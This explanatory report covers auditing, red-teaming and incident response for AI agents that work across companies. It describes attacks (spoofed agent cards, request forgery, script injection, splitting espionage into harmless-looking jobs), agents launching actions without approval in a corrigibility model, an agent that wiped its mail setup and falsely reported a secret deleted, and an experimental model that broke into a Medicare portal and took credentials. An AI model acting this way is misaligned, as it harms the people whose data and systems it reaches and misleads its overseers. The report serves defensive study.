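Zhao and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which an agent's signed log records three emails and the mail server's log shows four. The three entries pass every check. The agent may have sent the fourth email without logging it, or a person may have sent it from the same account. Someone with only the agent's log can't detect the discrepancy, because the log would look the same if there were no fourth email.

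Zhao and colleagues therefore propose three verdicts on a claim such as "the carrier used the addresses only for delivery". One proven exception *contradicts* the claim. To *support* it, an auditor needs evidence that the records include every use. Otherwise the claim is *undecidable*, and the auditor should name the missing record. They also cite *Hearsay* (Dai and colleagues, 2026), which tested 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's harness kept about itself. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, while a log kept outside the harness exposed all 28.

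The party that receives a request can keep such an outside record. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes a protocol called Sello, in which the service that an agent contacts writes the receipt:

1. The service records the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the input and output.
2. It encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, and signs it with its own key.
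3. It publishes the receipt in a public log, which adds its own time. If someone steals the service's key, backdating a receipt won't hide when it reached the log.
4. The owner collects the receipts and compares them with what the agent reported.

On a laptop, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took about 0.28, not counting network time. Computing time is unlikely to prevent adoption, but Figuera says no service had adopted Sello and that services have little reason to. A service can also collude with the agent's operator, and an action that involves no participating service leaves no receipt. The public log may return only ten receipts when twenty exist, and all ten will pass their checks.

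Sello would help the small shop whose purchasing agent runs on a software firm's computers, because the shop would get evidence that the firm can't forge. It would help the supplier less, because if the carrier's agent sent the addresses to an advertising company, that company's receipt would go to the carrier, as the agent's owner. The supplier would see the receipt only if the contract required the carrier to hand it over. The supplier can still ask the carrier to sign a receipt for the addresses that includes the words "for delivery only", so the carrier can't later deny knowing the terms.

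### A breach that neither log reveals

On 2 March, the sales agent sends the carrier the 400 addresses. The carrier's booking agent copies them into the carrier's customer list and records where they came from, but not the restriction. On 9 March, the carrier's marketing agent sends the list to an advertising company.

| Log | Entry | Why the action passes the local check |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's | Release 7731: 400 addresses to the carrier, for delivery only | The supplier may share addresses for delivery |
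| Carrier's | Campaign 52: 400 addresses from release 7731, for advertising | The carrier allows advertising to people on its customer list |

An auditor needs both logs to find the breach, because the supplier's log records the restriction and the carrier's log records the use that violated it. Read separately, the logs show a proper release and an approved campaign.

The companies can do this without exchanging logs. Before the campaign starts, the carrier's software checks with the supplier's software whether release 7731 allows advertising. It doesn't, so the carrier's software blocks the campaign. The supplier learns that the carrier considered advertising, and the carrier learns only that the release doesn't allow it. Neither company sees the other's prices or the rest of its customers. If nobody checked in advance, an auditor at the carrier could later run the same check for each use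 in the carrier's log and discover the breach.

Wu and Gong named this kind of failure a *context-fragmented violation* in *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (April 2026). Each action passes a check based on what the acting agent's side knows, but together the actions break a rule. In their example, a research department's agent logs a repair to a secret project called Titan. A marketing agent, which doesn't know that the name is confidential, mentions the repair in an email to customers. More generally, checks on each part of a task can miss harmful work that is split among agents.

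Wu and Gong's remedy, Distributed Sentinel, places a small program called a sidecar beside each agent to intercept its messages and tool calls. When the research agent sends its log entry, its sidecar attaches a signed token that points to the source record and carries the restriction. The token depends on where the information came from, so it stays attached even if another agent rewrites "Titan repair" as "recent improvements". Before the marketing agent can send its email, its sidecar tries the action on a copy of the local records and checks the local rules. It then queries the research sidecar, which returns only true or false for whether the restriction allows the email. A single "false" blocks the action.

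They tested this on 200 invented scenarios, 160 violations and 40 safe cases. In the table, precision is the share of blocked cases that were violations.

| Method | Violations caught | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 48% | 100% | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.4 judging each action by itself | 74% | 100% | 0.85 |
| Distributed Sentinel | 96% | 93% | 0.95 |
| Blocking every action | 100% | 80% | 0.89 |

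The last row is a calculation, not one of Wu and Gong's tests. It shows that F1 overstates how well a cautious system performs when four in five cases are violations. Distributed Sentinel's figures imply that it caught about 154 violations but blocked about 11 of the 40 safe cases. The safe cases were designed to resemble violations, so the rate in ordinary work could be lower. Still, a carrier would not accept a system that blocked a quarter of its legitimate deliveries.

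The experiments suggest that sharing facts between sidecars matters. F1 fell to 0.62 without the queries and to 0.53 without the tokens. Wu and Gong also report that eight models had violation rates from 13.8% (Claude Opus 4.6) to 97.5% (GPT-5.4-mini) without the system, compared with 3.1% to 6.2% with it. The rates without the system may be unreliable, because the paper's breakdown by type of violation adds up to only about 4% for Opus 4.6.

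The domains in this study are departments of one organisation, such as research, marketing and personnel, so one employer can order them all to install a sidecar and answer truthfully. The supplier has no such authority over the carrier. Only 10 of the 200 scenarios are "cross-org" cases, in which internal data goes to a partner or competitor. The system caught all ten, but the sample is small and doesn't show that separate companies could run the system together. Wu and Gong also assume that no attacker has taken over an agent.

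### What happens when one side answers falsely

A yes-or-no query reveals little, which also makes a false answer hard to notice.

| Who is dishonest | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Says that the release allows advertising | The campaign goes ahead, and the supplier may blame the carrier |
| Supplier | Says that the release doesn't allow delivery notices | Legitimate work stops |
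| Carrier | Asks about delivery, then uses the addresses for advertising | The breach goes ahead after an honest answer |
| Carrier | Tells the supplier's auditor that it used the release only for delivery | The audit finds nothing |

Signed questions and answers help settle the first three cases afterwards. The carrier can produce the supplier's "yes", and the supplier can show that the carrier asked only about delivery. In the last case, a signature proves that the carrier gave the answer but not that the answer is true.

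For sensitive queries between organisations, Wu and Gong suggest a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows mathematically that an answer follows from certain records without revealing them. This would catch a company that answers "no" when its records imply "yes". But if the carrier left the advertising campaign out of its records, it could produce a valid proof of a false answer. The claim that the carrier used the addresses only for delivery is then undecidable under the rule that Zhao and colleagues propose, because the only record of how the addresses were used comes from the carrier.

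The supplier can create independent evidence by adding a few decoys to the list, such as the homes of its own staff, with names spelled in a way it uses only for this carrier. If an advertisement arrives under one of those names, the supplier has evidence of misuse that doesn't depend on the carrier's log. If the carrier advertises to a randomly chosen share *s* of the list and there are *k* decoys, the chance of reaching at least one is

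1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

If half the list receives advertising, the chance that at least one of five decoys receives it is 97%. A decoy gives the supplier a reason to demand the carrier's records and makes the contractual penalty a more credible deterrent. It doesn't show who at the carrier was responsible or rule out theft of the list.

### Choosing between local records and a central monitor

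| Method | Coverage | Privacy | Delay | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local logs | One company's own actions | Nothing leaves the company | Possibly weeks, if another company has to request them | Each company must log everything |
| Exchanged signed receipts | Handoffs between companies, but not later use | Mostly facts that both sides already know | Under a millisecond of computing to create one in Figuera's test | The receiver must issue honest receipts |
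| Joint queries | Each use that somebody asks about | One yes or no at a time | About a tenth of a second in Wu and Gong's test | One side must ask and the other must answer truthfully |
| Central monitor | Everything sent to it, including patterns across companies | Its operator can see data from every company | Short for live data, longer for logs sent in batches | The companies must trust its operator and each other's logs |

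A joint query takes a tenth of a second, mostly because a small language model has to work out which records a text refers to. A structured request with a release number could skip that step, although a query over the internet would add network time. Repeated queries weaken privacy, since ten well-chosen yes-or-no answers can single out one of 1,024 possibilities. The supplier should limit how many queries a partner can make and log them.

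A central monitor is the only one of the four that can look for a pattern nobody has thought to ask about, such as several carriers raising their prices at once. It can also follow one address from the retailer to the advertising company without waiting for three legal departments to release logs. Yang and colleagues agree that broader visibility can improve detection and attribution.

But the monitor can't see what companies leave out of the logs they send. The companies could instead route all their messages through the monitor, but then every transaction would depend on it. Yang and colleagues also warn that a wider view may come with less detail, and that central oversight concentrates sensitive information and control. A thief who breaks into the monitor could steal prices, routes and customer addresses from all three companies. If the monitor can block transactions, an attacker could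 use it to stop every truck, and a forged alert could provoke the same retaliation as a forged log entry.

A central monitor would let a thief steal all three companies' logs in one break-in. Suppose, for illustration, that each company has an independent 2% chance a year of having its own logs stolen. The chance that all three lose them in the same year is 1 in 125,000. A well-protected monitor might have only a 1% chance a year of a break-in, but that is still far more likely than three separate thefts. The companies would also still have their own logs to protect, so the monitor adds to their existing risk. It is worth having if the breaches it would reveal would do more harm than this extra exposure. It also helps only if somebody acts on what it finds. OpenAI had access to its own agents' activity and still missed the importance of their message board before the attack on Hugging Face.

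The companies can reduce the danger by limiting the monitor's data and powers. It could hold task numbers, purposes and hashes instead of addresses and prices, delete them after a few months, and raise alarms without being able to block anything. These limits make it less useful, since a monitor without prices can't detect price-fixing.

Three partners with a contract could reasonably start with signed receipts at each handoff and queries before any new use of customer data, using decoys to check whether partners are honest. The case for a central monitor is stronger in a marketplace with hundreds of carriers, because harmful patterns may involve companies that never deal with each other directly. In either case, the rules should cover queries that get no answer. If the supplier's server is down, the carrier's drivers should still be able to use the addresses for deliveries, but every other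 use should wait.

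## Testing whether the combined system is secure

Logs and decoys reveal a breach after it has happened. Before the retailer, the supplier and the carrier let their agents handle real orders, they can attack the combined system themselves to see which attacks succeed. Each company has probably tested its own agent already, but those tests can miss failures that occur only when the three agents interact.

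### Why separate passes are not enough

A *corrigible* agent lets people oversee it, correct it and shut it down. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that individually corrigible agents can stop being corrigible as a group.

In their model, an agent can act at once, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. It is corrigible if it expects waiting to turn out at least as well as the other two. Waiting helps because the person knows whether the action is good and the agent doesn't. It also has a cost, because the person sometimes decides wrongly. Suppose the agent's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, and *β* measures how erratic the person is. The agent then waits if

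|*μ*| ≤ *σ*² / (2*β*).

An uncertain agent therefore waits more readily than a confident one, and any agent waits less readily for an erratic supervisor.

In their main example, two agents each control one advertising campaign for the same firm, and one manager oversees both. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, with *σ* and *β* both equal to 1. If both campaigns run, they share a budget and are together worth 40% of the first campaign's value plus 60% of the second's. The threshold for waiting is 0.5, so either agent would wait if the other were switched off. The table gives what each agent expects, with agent 1's figure first.

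| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |

When agent 2 is off, agent 1 prefers to wait (0.49 against 0.48). In the other two columns it prefers to act, because waiting would let the manager run only the other campaign, which agent 1 expects to lose money. Agent 2 reasons the same way when agent 1 acts. So both launch without approval, although each would expect about 0.4 if both waited.

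If the value of running both campaigns were the sum of their separate values, the group would be corrigible exactly when each agent was. A small bonus for running both can change this. With a bonus of 0.15, an agent that values its campaign at 0.40 waits when alone, but values it at 0.55 once it expects the other agent to act. The analysis also assumes that two agents choose at the same moment, can't communicate and answer to one person. The failure also requires that the agents can launch a campaign without the manager's approval, so software that blocked unapproved launches would prevent it.

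Agrawal and colleagues expect separate overseers to make matters worse, but they haven't proved it. An earlier version of their paper describes a situation closer to the order case, in which two nations' cyber-defence systems each do best to wait if the other waits and to act if the other acts. The payoffs are invented, but the Friday truck could create the same incentive. A purchasing agent that normally waits for a manager might book at once if it expected the sales agent to take the truck, and testing the purchasing agent alone wouldn't reveal this.

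This is mathematics about ideal decision-makers, not an experiment with LLMs. Evidence also comes from real systems, including Anthropic's three agents with incompatible orders. Anderson describes a hacking group, GTG-1002, that had Claude split an espionage campaign into jobs that each looked harmless, then gave them to other copies of Claude. Each copy could therefore pass a test of whether it refuses harmful requests.

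Operators can't yet rely on model developers to test whether the combined system is secure. As of late August 2026, Anderson knew of only two multi-agent evaluations in system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models. They were a set of basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5 and a simulated business competition called Vending Bench Arena.

### Running one attack with and without the link

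When the companies mapped the theft of the televisions, they could consider in theory how much harm would remain without the link between their agents. They can now measure it by running the same attack with and without the link.

Suppose they test the false address on the product sheet, using invented orders and simulated trucks. In the first set of runs, the sales agent reads the sheet and writes to the order record, which the booking agent then reads. In the second set, the booking agent works alone and reads the sheet directly. An attack succeeds if a truck goes to the wrong address. 30 of 100 attacks succeed when the two agents are linked, compared with 12 of 100 when the booking agent works alone.

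The difference is 18 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much it would vary from one set of tests to another, is

√(0.30 × 0.70/100 + 0.12 × 0.88/100) ≈ 0.056.

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 7 to 29 points. The link very probably adds risk, but the companies don't know whether it adds a little or a lot. If the rates stayed the same, running 400 attacks in each set would halve the interval's width, so it would run from about 12.5 to 23.5 points.

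This calculation treats all 200 runs as independent. If the companies use the same 100 attack texts in both sets, they can compare the results text by text. If every text that worked without the link also worked with it, the interval narrows to about 10 to 26 points. Running ten texts ten times each would widen the interval, because runs of the same text tend to give similar results. Agents can still give different results on identical inputs, so *Towards Unifying Quantitative Security Benchmarking for Multi Agent Systems* (2025) recommends averaging over repeated runs.

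Everything else has to stay the same, including the model, the tools and the order. The researchers should also send ordinary orders through both versions, because a booking agent that can no longer book anything will also look secure. *Agent-Canary-Mas* (2026) uses a related design that leaves the link in place. The two versions in each matched pair have the same model, tools and connections, and differ only in what a participant can put into the protocol's messages and records.

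Yang and colleagues distinguish several ways that interaction between agents can contribute to a failure. If 30 attacks succeed when the agents are linked, testers can use the number that succeed without the link to help decide where to spend money.

| Successes without the link | Role of the link | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|
| About 30 | It makes little difference | The agent that fails by itself |
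| 12 | It makes an existing weakness worse | Both the agent and the link |
| 0 | The failure may need the combination | The link |
| 50 | It protects the system | The agent, while keeping the link |

The last row can occur, for example, when a second agent notices something the first missed. The third row needs some caution, because an attack with a true success rate of 3% would fail all 100 attempts in about one test out of twenty.

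Comparing results with and without the link is meaningless for collusion, because there would be no collusion without the link by definition. To test for price-fixing, the companies should keep all the carriers and change how they interact, for instance by comparing prices when carriers submit sealed quotes with prices when they post quotes on a public board. A test for vote-rigging should likewise keep all the voters and change how they interact.

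### What 44 evaluations leave out

Published tests seldom make these comparisons. Yang and colleagues audited 44 works whose main purpose is to evaluate the security of multi-agent systems. In 21 of them, the failure could also have happened to a single agent, but only six made the comparison with one. In 36 works, at least one failure had no single-agent counterpart, and only 12 of those varied the relation between the agents. (Some works appear in both counts.) The others show that an attack works on a group of agents, but not whether the group affects the result.

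The audit also found that attack success rates are rarely comparable across works. Thirteen works calculated one, but they counted different events. Suppose an attacker sends 20 messages in each of ten runs, and one message gets through in each of six runs. The success rate is 60% per run and 3% per message. A company comparing two products could choose the wrong one if one report gives the rate per run and the other gives it per message.

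The largest gap for independent operators is that the tests barely cover changes in membership. Membership was fixed in 42 of the 44 works, and the other two let a single administrator's system create a few new agents. Such tests provide little evidence about how a stranger gains admission, how trust changes as agents work together, or whether a former partner actually loses access. Only 18 works gave the exact number of agents.

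These counts depend on how the reviewers classified each work, and another team might classify some differently, but a few disputed cases would not close the gap. Reid and colleagues also list multi-agent evaluation among the missing methods that their recommended controls depend on.

Some newer tests do put the agents on opposite sides of a boundary. *ConVerse*, by Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, sets a user's personal assistant against the agents of outside service providers in travel, property and insurance, using 611 attacks on privacy and 253 on security. The 300 attack cases in TAMAS, by Kavathekar and colleagues, instead target teams of agents within one system.

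### Five questions to ask about a defence

A test result is hard to interpret unless the operator has said what the defence is supposed to do. Yang and colleagues describe a defence by the path it should block and by what it can observe, change and repair, and what it has to trust. The table turns these into questions and applies them to one defence in the order case, a rule in the carrier's dispatch software that stops trucks from going to a new address unless the retailer has signed the address.

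| Question | Answer for the address rule | A test that could prove the answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Which path does it block? | From a false entry in the order record to a diverted truck | Send the same address in a direct message or through the drivers' app |
| What does it see? | The address and the signature, but not the reason for the change | Mislead the purchasing agent into signing a false address |
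| What can it change? | It can hold a truck that has not left | Change the address once the truck is on the road |
| What does it trust? | The retailer's key, and that every route change goes through the dispatch software | Use a key that the retailer has withdrawn |
| What can it repair? | Nothing, so the false entry stays in the record | Check whether staff can find and remove the entry and everything based on it |

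The rule would have stopped the theft of the televisions. But it adds almost no protection if the purchasing agent automatically signs any address it finds in the record, because the thief then needs only one more step. A test of the carrier's software alone would miss this, since the signature would be genuine, so the retailer has to test how its own agent decides what to sign.

Yang and colleagues found that researchers test recovery less directly than prevention. The address rule has a similar weakness, because it holds a truck but leaves the false address in the record. That address could still mislead an agent that uses the record to reserve a loading slot. The companies need a separate procedure to correct the record, and they need to test that procedure too.

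### Two weeks of attacks on live agents

A checklist covers only the attacks its users have thought of. *Agents of Chaos*, the February 2026 study in which twenty researchers tried to break six agents, shows how people can find attacks it misses. Shapira and colleagues set up the agents in OpenClaw, an open-source program for running AI assistants. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner and talked to people and other agents by email and on Discord. The agents could run any command and rewrite their own instructions.

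The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches in two weeks and described eleven cases of failure in detail. One agent gave a researcher who was not its owner a list of 124 emails, and then the full text of nine that had nothing to do with him. Another refused when asked for a Social Security number in an email, and would have passed a test consisting only of that request. But when asked to forward the whole email, it did so without removing the number, bank details or medical information.

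In a third case, a researcher asked an agent called Ash to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it wiped its own email setup and reported that the secret was gone. Ash's owner could still see the message on the email provider's website. In the order case, testers should therefore check where the simulated truck went instead of accepting the booking agent's report.

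Other attacks failed. The agents refused to help forge an email, and in one case they coordinated with each other over a suspicious request for their configuration files. Shapira and colleagues describe five such failed attacks and eleven cases where the agents failed. These counts don't give a failure rate, because the researchers chose the cases to show that serious failures are possible and say they did not try to estimate how often such failures occur.

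The setup also limits what a carrier can learn from the study. The agents had far more power than a booking agent needs, people prompted most of their actions, and their scheduling software often failed. Many of the failures required only one person deceiving one agent. The study is therefore mainly useful as a source of attacks that operators can test with and without a link between agents.

The test also had effects outside the laboratory. Ash wrote about the secret on Moltbook, a public social network for agents, and another agent there listed Ash as a credential thief. OpenAI's July test, which ended in an attack on Hugging Face, did much more harm. Companies that test agents with live internet access need to limit what those agents can reach.

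### Six attacks on the protocol

*A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) ran six attacks on the A2A project's official sample systems in travel, healthcare and finance. The attacks used A2A's own cards, tasks and files.

| Attack | What the attacker does | What counts as a success |
|---|---|---|
| Card spoofing | Publishes ten altered copies of a genuine agent card | The client picks a copy |
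| Capability cloaking | Registers an agent that has functions its card doesn't mention | The system does its normal tasks worse |
| Cycle overflow | Leads agents to pass work round in a circle | Time runs out before there is a result |
| Half-open task flooding | Starts many tasks that need more input, then never sends it | The number of waiting tasks passes a set limit |
| Request forgery | Sends a file link that points inside the victim's network | A marker string planted there comes back |
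| Script injection | Hides code in a finished document | The code runs in the user's browser |

Several of the attacks succeeded every time, and Li and colleagues conclude that current A2A deployments lack robust safeguards. Tests of sample systems cannot support so broad a conclusion, because developers publish samples to show how a protocol works, and a company may add protections before using one. The success rates also need to be compared with a baseline. In the spoofing test, a client that chose at random among the eleven cards would pick a false one 91% of the time, so a high rate might only mean that the client could not tell them apart. A client that already held the genuine agent's key could reject the copies.

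The results are more convincing where they agree with other work. Shapira and colleagues also report agents caught in loops, uncontrolled resource use and denial of service, although their agents communicated by Discord and email. Half-open task flooding and cycle overflow cause similar problems by exploiting how A2A tracks task progress. A supplier that sets its own time limits can test for both attacks in an afternoon.

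Li and colleagues also pair their attacks with ordinary tasks to measure how much usefulness a system loses as it becomes safer. The carrier should likewise test its address rule on legitimate deliveries. If the rule stops every diversion but also holds one legitimate delivery in ten, the dispatchers will soon look for a way round it.

### Testing jointly without exposing each company's systems

The three companies can test their agents together without showing each other prompts, source code or customer data. Each runs a test copy of its agent on its own computers and connects it to the others through the protocol they normally use. They use invented orders and agree on what counts as a failure, such as a truck sent to an address that the retailer didn't choose.

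A marker string like the one in the request-forgery test lets a company detect a leak without revealing a real secret. The supplier could give an invented order a unit price of $417.93 and ask the carrier to search its test logs for that number. If it appears, the price has leaked. After the tests, the companies need to exchange only how many attacks they tried and how many succeeded, with and without each link. They can share more detail about the failures they have to fix together.

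The parties to a test should agree on its rules in writing. For high-risk systems, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording whether the attacker is an insider or an outsider, which tools the attacker can use, how far the attacker may go in deceiving people, and what counts as success. If the test involves more than one company, the rules should also name someone at each company who can stop it.

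A company can do much of the testing before it involves a partner. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) provides more than 50 simulated environments that testers can reset to a chosen state before each attack. The retailer could use a simulated supplier to find the obvious faults in its purchasing agent. It would still need the real supplier's agent for the final test, because the simulated one has a different model and different instructions.

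Another method is *shadow mode*, in which an agent works on real inputs while software blocks any changes it tries to make. This shows how the agent handles ordinary work without letting it do damage, but it is harder to use across companies. A message from the purchasing agent may cause the carrier's live agent to reserve a real truck, so either the retailer's software must block outgoing messages or the carrier's agent must also run in shadow mode.

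A joint test also relies on honesty, because the supplier could enter a more cautious agent than the one it uses every day or leave some failures out of its count. A neutral tester could run the attacks and report the totals, but would charge fees and need some access. A cheaper check is a contract that lets partners send a few harmless test orders to the live service without notice. If the live agent falls for tricks that the test copy resisted, the partners can ask the supplier to explain the difference.

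### When a change voids an earlier result

A test result applies only to the system the companies tested. Yang and colleagues warn that changes in membership, routing, delegation or shared state can undermine the assumptions behind a defence, even while the system is running. The companies should therefore record the models, members and permissions behind each result, and treat affected results as void if any of them changes.

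| Change | Why the old result may no longer hold | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| The carrier gives its booking agent a new model | The new model may believe what the old one rejected | Every attack that an agent's judgement stopped |
| A courier gains access to the order record | An attacker has another way in | Admission, and every path that passes through the record |
| The booking agent gains permission to issue refunds | An attack that once did no harm can now cost money | Every attack that ever influenced the booking agent |

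For the last row, the companies need to keep records of attacks that misled an agent but caused no loss. A false message that made the booking agent describe an order as cancelled may have been harmless when the agent could only book trucks. Once the agent can issue refunds, the same message could lead it to refund that order.

Changing the model affects some test results more than others. If the address rule is ordinary software, it will reject an unsigned address whichever model proposes it. But a new model might find another way to redirect a truck, such as messaging the driver, so the companies should still repeat the tests that look for ways around the rule.

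A model can also change without the carrier's knowledge if the supplier updates it under the same name. Running a short set of attacks every week would help detect this. If 20 independent attacks all used to fail and each now has a 10% chance of success, there is an 88% chance that at least one will succeed. A smaller change could go unnoticed for weeks.

The unknown courier is harder to test because the purchasing agent may try to hire it within minutes, and a joint test takes days. The results for the three regular partners don't cover the courier. The retailer can deny the courier's agent access to the order record until it has tested the system with that agent included.

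## Responding to an incident that spans operators

Even careful tests miss some attacks, which the three companies then have to deal with. None of them can command the other two, so each needs a response that it can start alone and that still works if a partner is slow to answer, wrong about what happened, or responsible for the attack.

### Eight steps and who can take them

The table lists the steps in the order that usually limits the damage. A company should pause its own agent before giving notice, because it needs nobody's permission to do so. Staff should copy evidence before cutting links, since cutting them may end the company's access to shared records. They should repair records only after cutting the links, so that no agent writes the false entry back. But if goods are still leaving, staff should cut the links first and accept that some evidence may be lost.

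| Step | Who can act | If the other company is slow | If it is mistaken | If it is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise that another operator is involved | Whoever sees an effect that its own logs can't explain | Assume it is involved until its records show otherwise | Compare entry numbers, not recollections | Rely on other sources |
| Contain | Each company, for its own agents | Carry on alone | Keep the agent paused until the facts agree | Also pause agents that read its messages |
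| Notify | The company that noticed | Call the second contact, then a director | Ask for one specific check | Warn other partners and the police first |
| Preserve evidence | Each company, and the host of any shared record | Ask in writing that it stop deleting logs | Keep both versions | Copy everything within reach before it learns of the inquiry |
| Cut links and authority | Whoever issued the grant or hosts the record | Block its messages at one's own end | Cut only the disputed path | Cut every link and replace every credential it has held |
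| Repair records | The company that owns each field | Mark the entry as disputed | Send the dispute to the arbiter | Move the record to a new host |
| Verify | Each company, then a partner or outside tester | Stay disconnected | Repeat the test together | Give its assurances no weight |
| Reconnect | Both companies, by agreement | Use another partner meanwhile | Return in stages | Do not reconnect |

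### A false delivery order

Suppose the order record shows that the retailer wants three truckloads of televisions sent to a storage unit outside town. The retailer's signature on the order is genuine, because a message from the supplier's agent misled the purchasing agent into signing an order with a thief's address. One truck left at 8:00 on Tuesday, another leaves at 10:00, and the third leaves on Wednesday.

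1. *Recognise.* At 9:05, the first driver calls the carrier's dispatcher because the storage unit looks abandoned. The booking matches a signed order, so the carrier's own logs can't explain the odd address.
2. *Contain.* The dispatcher recalls the driver, holds the 10:00 truck and pauses the booking agent. She doesn't shut the agent down, because that could erase its working memory. Staff book other customers' trucks by hand.
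3. *Notify.* At 9:12, she calls the retailer and the supplier on the numbers in the contract. She avoids the order record, which the thief may be able to read. The retailer's clerk looks up the order, sees the signature and says the address is right. She asks which employee requested it, and he can't find one. The retailer pauses its purchasing agent. The supplier doesn't answer.
4. *Preserve evidence.* The retailer and the carrier copy their logs, the messages and the paused agents' memory. They send each other hashes of the copies to expose any later change. They ask the supplier in writing to suspend automatic deletion.
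5. *Cut links and authority.* The retailer withdraws the grant behind the order, and the carrier's dispatch software rejects anything that relies on it, including Wednesday's booking. The supplier is still silent, so the retailer blocks the sales agent's messages at its own end.
6. *Repair records.* The retailer corrects the address, and the carrier cancels the bookings based on it. At noon the supplier calls back. It finds the false line in a manufacturer's product sheet and removes the copy its agent had stored.
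7. *Verify.* All three companies search their systems for the address, and the supplier finds it in an order for refrigerators. They then send the original message to test copies of their agents. Until the supplier has finished its search, the others know only that their own systems are clean.
8. *Reconnect.* On Thursday, the sales agent returns with permission to send fixed fields only. For two weeks, a person at the retailer approves every new address.

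If the supplier itself had planted the address, the carrier could still have saved the televisions, because none of the urgent steps needed the supplier's help. But finding other affected orders would have been much harder.

The dispatcher called her partners within minutes, when she knew very little. A simple calculation supports her. Suppose the retailer suspects a false order, and only the carrier can hold the next truck, which has $30,000 of goods on board. An hour of checking would settle the matter, but the truck would be gone by then. A false alarm costs $500 in staff time. If *p* is the probability that the order is false, calling at once is cheaper when

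30,000*p* > 500(1 − *p*), which gives *p* > 1.6%.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI chose to establish the facts first. In June 2026, it assigned an experimental model to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions. The model lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products, and it got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal that the agency Services Australia runs. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement, which says that the model ran commands, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records.

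Emails and text messages that the government later gave to parliament show in detail how one organisation told another what its agent had done. The portal was an ordinary website, so this was not a failure between two agents. The times below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on those messages.

| Australian Eastern Standard Time | Event | Time since the previous event |
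|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4 to 5 a.m. | The model gets into the portal | |
| 12 August | OpenAI has documented the incident by this date | 54 days |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails an address meant for security tips from the public | 29 days |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | Services Australia finds the email in a daily check | About 36 hours |
| 15 September, 6 p.m. | Services Australia takes the portal offline | 4 days |
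| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 4 days |

Most accounts date the access to 18 June, the date in California at the time, and count 84 days until the notice. The actual elapsed time was just under 83 days. Logging everything in UTC helps avoid such discrepancies.

Immediate notification would have saved only 29 of those days. OpenAI needed better monitoring to shorten the 54 days before it noticed, and Services Australia needed a faster way to receive and check warnings, since the portal stayed online for more than five days after the email.

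Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he said the company had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and that he agreed the breach might not have come to light without OpenAI's email. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that he also said staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts. OpenAI says it now notifies affected organisations before it fully understands an incident. Kwon said real-time monitoring had let the company warn the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. These accounts are the company's own testimony, and the reports of the hearing mention no independent check of them.

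The notice was also inaccurate, despite the delay. The September email reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, and a briefing for the responsible minister repeated this eight days later. OpenAI's public statement of 28 September then listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The error matters because the owner of a system should replace exposed credentials immediately. Recipients of a first notice should treat it as provisional and prepare for the incident to be worse than reported.

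The government's first account may have been too mild as well. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the contact with three other sites "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI later said that its agents had used an exposed access key to query a Victorian health reporting system, though it was unclear how much of the system's information should have been accessible.

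On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the incident. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), it released the recommendations but not the findings, so the public account of what the model did still comes largely from OpenAI.

In another case of late disclosure, OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki in 2026, and the company confirmed it only after Reuters had reported it, according to Fortune (2026). Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about it for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

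### What to agree beforehand

After the breach, OpenAI had to work out whom to tell and how soon. Companies that trade regularly can settle this in a contract. Reid and colleagues compare their federated tier to a flight from Sydney to Singapore. The flight involves two regulators and two air traffic control systems, but it is routine because a shared framework covers both countries. For agents, they describe an agreement that sets duties to disclose and test, the standards each agent must implement, and a process for disputes. Shared infrastructure supports the agreement with identity systems, monitoring across all participants, and circuit breakers that halt activity when a suspicious pattern appears.

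The analysis does not cover cases in which the people behind an agent break the agreed rules. A contract has to cover those cases, so it must also state who pays and what each party may stop.

| Term | A possible clause for the three companies | Why it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts | Two named people at each company, available by phone at all hours | A warning to a general inbox may sit unread |
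| Notice period | A call within an hour of a serious suspicion, a written notice within a day, then daily updates | Partners can act before anyone knows the cause |
| Log retention | One year, with no deletion after a report | A company may discover an incident months later |
| Stop rights | Any company may freeze one order for four hours without proof | Staff needn't fear a penalty for an honest false alarm |
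| Liability | Each company pays for what its agent signs, and pays less if it gives prompt notice | Silence becomes less attractive |
| Dispute resolution | An outside arbitrator decides from the preserved logs within 30 days | No company judges its own agent |
| Conditions for return | The cause is clear, new keys are in place, and the attack fails when repeated | Pressure to resume trading doesn't decide the date |

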